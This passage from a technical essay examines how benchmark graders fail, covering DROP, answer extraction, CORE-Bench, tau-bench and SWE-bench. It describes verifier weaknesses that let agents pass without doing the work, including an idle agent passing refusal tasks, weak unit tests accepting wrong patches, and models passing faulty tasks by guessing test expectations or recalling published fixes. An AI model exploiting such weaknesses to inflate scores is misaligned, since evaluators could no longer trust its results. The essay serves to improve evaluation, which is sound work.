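Even if the numbers had matched, the output would have scored only 25%, because just one of its seven remaining words was in the reference. The extra words appeared because the harness did not stop a model's output until the first full stop. Stronger models imitated the layout of the examples in the prompt, so they gave the answer, left a blank line and began inventing another passage. The same rule cut off decimals, so a model about to write 12.25 produced only 12. Researchers at Zeno examined the outputs of five models and found that none had got a single decimal answer right.

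To repair the scores, Hugging Face cut the saved outputs at the first line break instead and recalculated. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, which was encouraging. But the repair could not restore missing digits, and a fault that lowered all models' scores equally would not have reduced the agreement.

Fixing DROP properly meant running the models again. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the output had stopped at the decimal point. Of the other outputs, 40% ended in a number that the harness might have cut short. Counting normalisation errors as well, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

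EleutherAI's code also followed the official DROP code very strictly, so correcting it would have meant designing a new version of the benchmark's scoring. Hugging Face removed DROP until someone designed one. The forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, written by a user, lists the six benchmarks in the leaderboard's second version, and DROP is not among them.

GSM8K, which joined the leaderboard at the same time as DROP, had a similar fault. Its harness cut off a model's output at a colon, so an answer containing "we add the three speeds:" lost the calculation that followed. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives this as one of the reasons for replacing all the evaluations.

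### Extracting answers after a page of reasoning

Most current models reason in writing before they answer, so the harness can't compare the probabilities of the answer letters straight after the question and has to extract the answer from the text instead. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of getting an answer from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: letter probabilities, a list of 18 regular expressions, and xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers. Four people also read a sample of 1,000 outputs and recorded which option, if any, the model had chosen.

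The table shows how well each method agreed with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Method | Free response | Reasoning, then answer | Answer only, in a fixed format | After solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
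| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When models had to answer in a fixed format, the choice of extraction method changed no model's score by more than one point on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. When models reasoned first, xFinder gave scores 0.6 to 6.1 points higher than regular expressions did. The choice of method even determined whether reasoning seemed to help Mistral 7B. Compared with a free response, reasoning first lowered its score from 55.2% to 53.0% with regular expressions but raised it from 57.1% to 58.0% with xFinder. Forcing a short answer avoids this problem but can lower scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% that way and 75.8% when it could reason.

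xFinder has faults of its own. The human readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 outputs, often because the model had contradicted itself. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 test outputs in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another, and the larger xFinder model recognised only 1.9% of them as invalid. They also gave it texts saying that one of the options was correct without saying which. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it returned a letter for 67.6% of these texts, and 82.3% of those letters were right. It had apparently solved the questions itself, so it could award a point for an answer that the tested model never gave.

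Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, which applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options per question, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with the strictest rule, 68.4% with the best of the five and 72.1% with the rule that EleutherAI's harness provides for that benchmark. The lowest score is partly artificial, because the five rules were written for the original MMLU. But the choice of rule also changed the ranking on MMLU itself. Qwen3-8B ranked ahead of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B under the strictest rule but behind both under a looser version of it.

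Jo and colleagues suggest asking the model again. The harness gives it the question and its own reasoning, adds "Answer:", and reads the short reply. On MMLU, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. They also read 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed, and the new method matched their reading far more often.

A second request might let a model solve the question from scratch instead of reporting its earlier answer. The paper reports that when Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and gave the final answers, it scored 86.9%, almost the same as the 87.1% Qwen scored when it gave them itself. Gemma could hardly have reached that score without using Qwen's reasoning. However, DeepSeek's R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it finished its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B finished them, so a stronger model seems to add some correct answers.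 Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps.

### Validating a reimplementation

Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect harness, required contributors to compare their implementations with the reference implementation (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). Contributors ran leading models on at least part of the benchmark, and the results had to match the reference within ±5%. A larger deviation required an investigation.

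These investigations were fairly common because benchmark authors often leave out settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Without those settings, investigators may never find out why scores differ. In 2024, Epoch AI measured an average of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, while the model's developer had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not tell which ones.

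The tolerance also has to allow for chance. Contributors to Inspect Evals often ran only 10–20% of a dataset, or as much as they could run for $100. On 100 questions drawn at random from a large benchmark, a model whose true score is 70% will score more than five points above or below that about 23% of the time, even if the new code is perfect. Agents' scores can vary more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that variation came from the agent and some from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria for each run.

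Evaluators can avoid most of this noise by running both versions of the scoring code on the same saved outputs and comparing each verdict. Suppose the reference code scores 1,000 outputs at 70% and the new code scores them at 67%. This three-point difference would pass a five-point tolerance, and the usual 95% interval for the difference between two independent scores, −1.1 to 7.1 points, includes zero. Now suppose the verdicts differ on 50 outputs, of which the reference code accepts 40 and the new code accepts the other ten. Abbas and colleagues give a formula for comparing two models question by question, which also works for two scoring programs. The score difference on each output is 1, 0 or −1, and the 95% interval is the mean difference ± 1.96 × SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of outputs. Here the interval is 1.6 to 4.4 points, which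 excludes zero, so the new code is stricter. The evaluator can then read the 50 outputs to find out why.

Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* asks contributors to compare total scores with the reference in a table of models, scores and differences, and to recompute a small subset by hand or with another implementation. It also asks them to record which discrepancies they consider acceptable and to pin the versions of the software packages they use. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* adds that contributors should tie the dataset to a specific revision and give each question a permanent identifier, which is needed to match verdicts from different runs.

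Inspect Evals, which the London non-profit Generality Labs now maintains, has since stopped accepting code for new evaluations. It lists evaluations that people host elsewhere, and has moved its older quality standards to a template that it does not enforce. For changes to existing evaluations, its *Technical Contribution Guide* still asks contributors to compare results with any reference implementation and explain discrepancies. If a change could affect scores, the evaluation gets a new version number.

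### Checking hosted copies of a model

An open model's score also depends on which company hosts it. When Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers, accuracy was around 80% with two and below 40% with two others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built a test for this. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. In each request the model can either call a tool, such as a web search, or reply in text. One measure is an F1 score for whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. The other is the share of its tool calls that have the required format. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 in November 2025:

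| Service | F1 against the official service | Tool calls | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Moonshot based the pass mark on measured noise. The model's choices are partly random, so Moonshot's own service averaged an F1 score of 84% over several runs, with a low of 82.7%. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 80%. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which runs at a higher temperature, the official service averaged 76% and the pass mark is 73%. A fixed pass mark five points below perfect agreement would have failed the official service in both cases.

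The test has helped find faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. At first it produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray code in the prompt and discarded tool calls whose identifiers were slightly irregular. After Moonshot corrected the prompt template, valid calls rose to 1,007. A benchmark run on the earlier setup would have counted mistakes in the prompt against the model.

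Another 318 calls still failed, many because the model had tried to use a tool that the request did not offer. Moonshot's official service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent. The official service's perfect formatting therefore depended partly on software that people who download the model do not get.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks that the company released later. One tests whether a provider enforces the right settings, because Moonshot had traced many odd benchmark scores to incorrect settings. Another uses competition mathematics problems with very long solutions to expose memory faults and losses from numerical compression that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

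### Agreement with a faulty reference

Two programs can agree and both be wrong. EleutherAI's DROP code took its treatment of line breaks from the official code. A version that read "10" correctly would have disagreed with the official scores, and a rule like ±5% would have flagged the better program as faulty. Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations among the main obstacles they met.

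Inspect Evals has separate checks for correctness. Its *Evaluation Checklist* calls for a report on whether the scoring measures what the evaluation is supposed to measure, and its best-practice guide recommends testing the scoring code with a "gold solver", a program that submits known correct answers.

A gold solver that submitted DROP's own reference answers would not have revealed either fault. A reference answer such as "10" has no line break after it, and the rule that stops a model's output at a full stop doesn't apply to stored answers. Adding a line break to each reference answer, as Xin did with mathematical answers, would have revealed the normalisation fault. People discovered the missing decimals only when they read the models' outputs.

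## CORE-Bench and τ-bench: one grader too strict, one too lenient

Reading outputs matters even more with agents than it did with DROP, because an agent may take hundreds of steps before the verifier checks an answer. Such reading can find verifier errors like those in two agent benchmarks. CORE-Bench's verifier rejected correct answers, which lowered one model's score by about 17 points. τ-bench's verifier gave passing marks on 38% of the airline tasks to an agent that did nothing.

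Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built CORE-Bench to test whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They chose 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences and wrote questions about what each paper's code produces, such as a neural network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the software, run the code and find the answers, and it passes a task only if every answer is right. In 2024 the best agent passed 21% of the 45 test tasks.

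### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95%

In November 2025 a Princeton team that maintains a public leaderboard for agents reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench. About a week later, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reported 95% for the same model, after the team had changed first the scaffold and then the grading.

The first run used CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.5, then sent the team a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With this scaffold and the same verifier, the model passed 35 of the 45 tasks (78%) instead of 19 (42%). Corrected grading added the remaining 17 points.

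The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows that the new scaffold did not help every model. These are the scores before any regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Kapoor was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later found from the logs that Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image of a figure in 62% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 3% with Claude Code. When agents fell back on an image after abandoning the paper's code, they passed only about half the time.

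The split into 36 points for the scaffold and 17 for the grading depends on the order of the two changes. The team regraded only the Claude Code run, so some of the 26 failures with CORE-Agent may also have been correct answers. On a corrected version of the benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a gap of three tasks. Some tasks and settings had changed by then, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to doubt that the scaffold alone added 36 points.

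### Prediction intervals from three runs

Some programs give slightly different results each time they run, for example because they use random numbers. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range calculated to contain the result of one more run 95% of the time.

Suppose the results vary around a mean with standard deviation σ. A new run then has variance σ², and the average of n earlier runs has variance σ²/n, so the difference between them has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Nobody knows σ, so the formula uses s, the standard deviation of the runs themselves, and makes up for the uncertainty in s with a multiplier t from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom:

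accepted range = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For three runs, t is 4.303 and the square root is 1.155, so the range is the mean ± 4.97s. Here is what that gives for three sets of runs:

| Results of the three runs | s | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| 78, 80, 82 | 2 | 70.1 to 89.9 |
| 79.9, 80.0, 80.1 | 0.1 | 79.5 to 80.5 |
| 96.124991, 96.124991, 96.124991 | 0 | 96.124991 only |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much a program's results vary, so the multiplier is large. For a noisy program, the range may be wide enough to accept wrong answers. But when all three runs agree, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single number. According to Anthropic, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Kapoor also mentions tiny floating-point differences, which can arise when the same calculation runs on another computer.

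Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. The interval measures this variation and doesn't account for how many digits an agent writes down, so a grader needs a separate allowance for rounding, like the one in MedPhysBench.

Such errors have a larger effect because an agent must get every answer right to pass a task. CORE-Bench has about two questions per paper. If a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers at random, an agent that answers both questions correctly still fails the task 19% of the time.

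Nadgir and colleagues changed the numeric grading in two ways. They widened each interval by the default tolerance of a standard Python function, and they accepted an unrounded answer when the reference was rounded. Neither change would cover Anthropic's example, where the answer is 96.12 and the reference is 96.124991. Those numbers differ by 0.005, but the tolerance is about one part in 100,000, or 0.001 for a number near 96. The second change applies to the opposite case, where the reference has fewer digits than the answer. A grader could instead round the reference to the same number of decimals as the answer, and require a minimum number of digits so that "100" doesn't pass.

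Submitting rounded copies of the stored answers, much as Xin did with rewritten mathematical answers, would have exposed the fault without running any agent.

### Eight tasks regraded, one removed

Kapoor's team read Opus 4.5's answers and found eight tasks that the grader could mark wrongly, because the accepted range was too narrow or the question had more than one valid reading. They marked all eight answers as correct and removed another task whose code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. In the two real failures that remained, the agent could not sort out software dependencies or identify the relevant results.

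These counts differ from the leaderboard score by one task. The automatic grader had marked ten tasks as failed, so changing eight to passes and removing one should leave one failure and a score of 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. The leaderboard gives 95.5%, which is 42 out of 44. Perhaps one of the eight had already passed.

When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and many runs ended while the agent was still trying to install software, so the grader had few correct answers to reject. A verifier that rejects 18% of correct outputs lowers the score of an agent with 21% true accuracy by about four points, or fewer than two of the 45 tasks, but lowers the score of an agent with 95% true accuracy by 17 points. Opus 4.5 also solved some tasks by valid methods that the team hadn't foreseen.

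Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was good enough for the first 80% of the benchmark but that people had to check the last 20%. Anthropic similarly advises that when a frontier model fails a task on all of many attempts, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model.

### The risk of regrading only one model's failures

The team reread the ten tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed but did not recheck the 35 passes included in the 95% figure. Checking only failures can raise a score but never lower it. The request came from an employee of the company that makes the model. The Princeton team validated the corrections, but a company has more reason to look for points its model wrongly lost than for points it didn't deserve.

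The other models kept their old scores. Sonnet 4.5, with the same scaffold, is still listed at 62.2%, or 28 of 45 tasks. Removing the broken task and crediting up to eight more passes could put its score anywhere from 63.6% to 81.8%. The 33-point difference between 95.5% and 62.2% therefore overstates the gap between the two models. The leaderboard prints Opus 4.5's automatic score, 77.8%, next to the corrected one, and the automatic score is the one to compare with other models.

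Nadgir and colleagues later audited passes as well as failures. Language models flagged suspicious runs, and people then read every failure and every flagged run. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, including seven with faulty grading and four that nobody could solve. In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order. An agent could answer another by counting the rows in a data file.

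So CORE-Bench was too lenient as well as too strict. The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7% on it, with a 95% interval from 76.4% to 95.9%. The interval is too wide to tell whether the earlier score of 95% was inflated. Kapoor's broader conclusion, that agents had nearly exhausted the benchmark, has held up, because Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent passed all 39 tasks.

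### An agent that passes by doing nothing

τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, looks up records in a database and changes them, and has to follow a written company policy. Many different conversations can lead to the right result, so the verifier mainly checks whether the database ends up in a target state, which comes from a stored sequence of correct actions. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, call this final-state evaluation.

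Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the target state is the unchanged database. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so the verifier passes it.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that this idle agent passes 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. Another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks ask for information, and the verifier looks for the stored text anywhere in the reply, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them. Because printing leaves the database unchanged, this agent also passes every task the idle agent does, for totals of 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks.

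Neither agent needs a language model, so a benchmark's creators can run both tests in minutes. Fixing the grader takes more thought. Keren and colleagues note that τ-bench can also check the agent's actions and what it tells the customer, but that most tasks leave these checks out of the main score. Requiring the agent to tell the customer that the change is impossible would stop the idle agent from passing. Requiring a fixed series of steps would stop it too, but Anthropic advises against this because agents often find valid routes that the designers didn't expect.

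### Correcting a score for the floor

Suppose an agent scores 50% on the airline tasks, where the floor score is 38%. A common correction subtracts the floor and divides by the room left above it:

(score − floor) / (1 − floor) = (0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.19

The corrected score is 19%. It comes from solving the verifier-error formula for true accuracy, assuming no false negatives and using the idle agent's pass rate as the false-positive rate.

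The correction is only approximate because it assumes that the agent passes every task the idle agent passes. A real agent can fail those tasks by giving in to the customer. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 need no change to the database and 31 need something more. A score of 50% means 25 passes, which could come about in several ways:

| Passed, of 19 no-change tasks | Passed, of 31 other tasks | Success rate on the other tasks |
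|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6 | 19% |
| 13 | 12 | 39% |
| 7 | 18 | 58% |

The formula gives 19% in all three cases. For the GPT-4o agent's 35%, it gives −5%, which is impossible as an accuracy and means the agent failed some tasks the idle agent passes. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately avoids this problem and preserves information about whether the agent refuses insistent customers, which is part of the job.

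### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks

Zhu and colleagues drew on a study of 17 benchmarks to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the verifier passes an agent if and only if the agent has succeeded.

To meet the checklist's criteria for task validity, benchmark creators should specify tool versions, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment at release. Freezing prevents faults like CORE-Bench's dead link. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points. The checklist also recommends writing a program that solves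 each task automatically and looking closely at odd results. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and agents that pass only the hard tasks may be using a shortcut.

The outcome checks depend on the type of verifier. One that searches for text should cope with negation, and an agent should not be able to pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. The creators of a judge should have evidence of its accuracy. For a verifier that compares final states, there are three requirements:

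- The accepted states should include every state that a successful agent could reach.
- The comparison should also cover things that the agent was supposed to leave alone.
- The target should be complex enough that a trivial change, or none, does not reach it.

τ-bench's no-change tasks fail the third requirement. A task with a legitimate refusal can't meet it through the database alone, because the correct final state is the initial one, so the verifier has to look at something else.

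Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten. They also used it to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden data from the delay. The verifier looked for the pause command in the database log, where it could appear even if the database never executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

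### Reading τ-bench's logs

The idle agent shows only that τ-bench was too lenient. To find out whether it was also too strict, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the logs of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks. They first identified tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They used these to write instructions for two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read failed runs and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. People then checked every task.

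They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer broke the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that agents were not allowed to cancel. Another eight had ambiguous instructions. The last eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading; in one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

The score was pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a pass^5 of 59%. The 13 models averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. An idle agent does the same thing every time, so its pass^5 on the full set would still be 38%, well above the models' 20.8%.

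The two averages imply that pass^5 on the faulty tasks was only about 1.6%. That fits the diagnosis, but the search began with tasks that agents kept failing, and dropping such tasks will always raise the average. The case for excluding them therefore rests on the manual check. Researchers at Amazon had separately reviewed the same tasks, and the comparison gives some idea of how reproducible such a check is:

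| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Share of these that Kirgis and colleagues also flagged | Share of their 25 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which is good evidence that the benchmark had many faulty tasks but weaker evidence about any particular task. The judges flagged nearly all of the 25 faulty tasks, but also many sound ones. They were therefore useful for narrowing the search but would have been poor at deciding which tasks to drop.

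Removing the faulty tasks doesn't fix the leniency and could make it worse. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. If the right outcome in most of these is no change, an agent that does nothing would score higher on the corrected set than on the original. Those 13 tasks still distinguish between real agents, though. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

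### Later versions and a rejected solution

According to Keren and colleagues, a later version of τ-bench, τ-Bench Verified, corrected dozens of invalid tasks. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds a telecoms domain, and leading models have come close to the top score on it. Keren and colleagues generated harder tasks for the same three domains. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate was 82% to 94% on the existing tasks and 28% to 61% on the new ones, depending on the domain and on which model played the customer.

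To check that each new task was solvable, they gave an agent the correct actions, shuffled and with some details missing, and had it attempt the task. They discarded or regenerated tasks the agent failed. A pass shows that an agent can reach the target state through a conversation with the customer, but not that the target is the only acceptable result.

Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better outcome than the stored solution did. The verifier failed the model's solution because the final database state did not match the target. The solution complied with the written policy, which was the only rule the model had, though an airline might not want its agents to use loopholes. The benchmark's creators could either accept the model's final database state as well or rewrite the policy to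 close the loophole.

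## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: unit tests as verifiers

The SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks uses unit tests to verify patches, which are sets of edits to a program's code. A unit test runs one part of a program on a chosen input and checks the outcome. Because the tests check what the code does instead of comparing it with a stored solution, they should accept any patch that makes the program behave correctly, even one the benchmark's designers never thought of. But developers wrote each test to check one particular patch, and audits have found that many of these tests reject other correct patches or accept incorrect ones.

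### How the harness grades a patch

The original SWE-bench tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer had already resolved. The developer's pull request, or proposed change, contained a fix and new tests. An agent gets the issue text and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests.

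According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the tests form two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether a patch has broken anything else. Because a patch has to pass every test in both groups, one faulty test can fail a correct patch.

In a good task, the tests match the issue. For example, one issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, was about a function that crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The new test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any patch that fixes the bug passes.

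Other tests require something the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for a diagram-drawing feature to read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that does the same work in a function with another name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

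Tests can also cover more than the issue describes. A SymPy developer fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod` in one pull request. The SWE-bench task describes only one, that the function overlooked zero as a solution to equations such as x⁵ = 17² mod 17. The tests cover all three, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the one described and then failed the tests for the other two.

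Weak tests cause the opposite error by letting incorrect code pass. In a SWE-bench Pro task from the Flipt project, the agent has to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only how the cache handles errors. A cache that never stores or returns anything would pass (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

### How 1,699 tasks became 500

By 2024, OpenAI had found that some SWE-bench tasks might be impossible, which would mean that scores understated what models could do. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task. They rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers gave a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained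 for SWE-bench Verified.

With the best scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set contained more easy tasks, which may explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks.

The screening did much less to address weak tests. Developers rated whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report that tests would accept invalid ones only in a free-text comment.

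### What the audit of 138 tasks can show

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults:

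| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation, as in the Pylint task | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests require behaviour missing from the description, as in the SymPy task | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble passing, which would include any impossible ones, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%, but noted that the figure depends on how strictly one judges.

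The true share could be higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Those tasks can be solved, since o3 solved them consistently, but their tests might still reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones. Tasks with weak tests are easier to pass, so they are more likely to be among the 362 than among the 138.

The audit doesn't give a corrected score either. A model that scores 80.9% passes about 404 of the 500 tasks. Its score on the 418 tasks not found faulty could be anywhere from 77%, if it passes all 82 faulty tasks, to 97%, if it fails them all.

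At least one model has since passed most of the faulty tasks, which OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). It failed 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. A model can do this by guessing what the tests expect or by remembering the published fix. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the developer's fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, which indicates that the models had seen them in training. Because of this and the faulty tests, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

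### Wrong patches that pass

Estimates of how many wrong patches pass the tests vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies. One found that 12.75% of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent passed the tests but were wrong, and the other put the figure at 7.8% for three systems on SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that the harness had marked as passing, partly because of errors in the parser, the part of the harness that reads the test results. Adding tests and correcting the parser changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions.

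Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) reached a higher estimate in *SWE-ABS*. They used language models to strengthen the tests for half of the benchmark's tasks, then reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of them. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The 19.8% is a share of the passing patches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of incorrect patches that pass, is higher. If 62.2% of the top agent's patches were correct, 37.8% were incorrect, and the original tests had accepted 44% of those incorrect patches (16.6 of the 37.8 percentage points).

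This calculation assumes that the stronger tests are right, which is debatable in at least one case. An issue in Django, a web framework, is a request for a new way of passing a password to a database program. The developer's fix also converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed the original test, which used only a text password. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because they fail when the password is a number. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a test that uses one arguably checks for unstated behaviour, like the tests in the SymPy task. Whether the old test is too weak or the new one too strict depends on whether a correct patch must behave like the developer's fix or only do what the issue describes.

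A different measure is the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one patch known to be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) first reported 28.5% for a sample of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Gupta and Joshi repeat that figure in their survey. Rajan has since corrected it to 22.4%, or 11 tasks, because in three of the original 14, every patch that passed contained the real fix.

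The rate also depends on what counts as wrong. It falls to 16.3% if only patches that a person judged wrong are counted, and to 8.2% if only patches that misbehave on an input stated in the issue are counted. With a newer language model, Rajan found passing patches that behaved differently from the developer's fix on 32.0% of the tasks, but some of those could be valid alternatives. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate for the whole benchmark may differ.

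Rajan's corrected version found that the gap in model scores between tasks with weak tests and other tasks was indistinguishable from what a random choice of tasks would give. The first version had reported that models scored 14 points higher on the tasks with weak tests, which seemed to show that models were benefiting from the weak tests.

### SWE-bench Pro and its error rates

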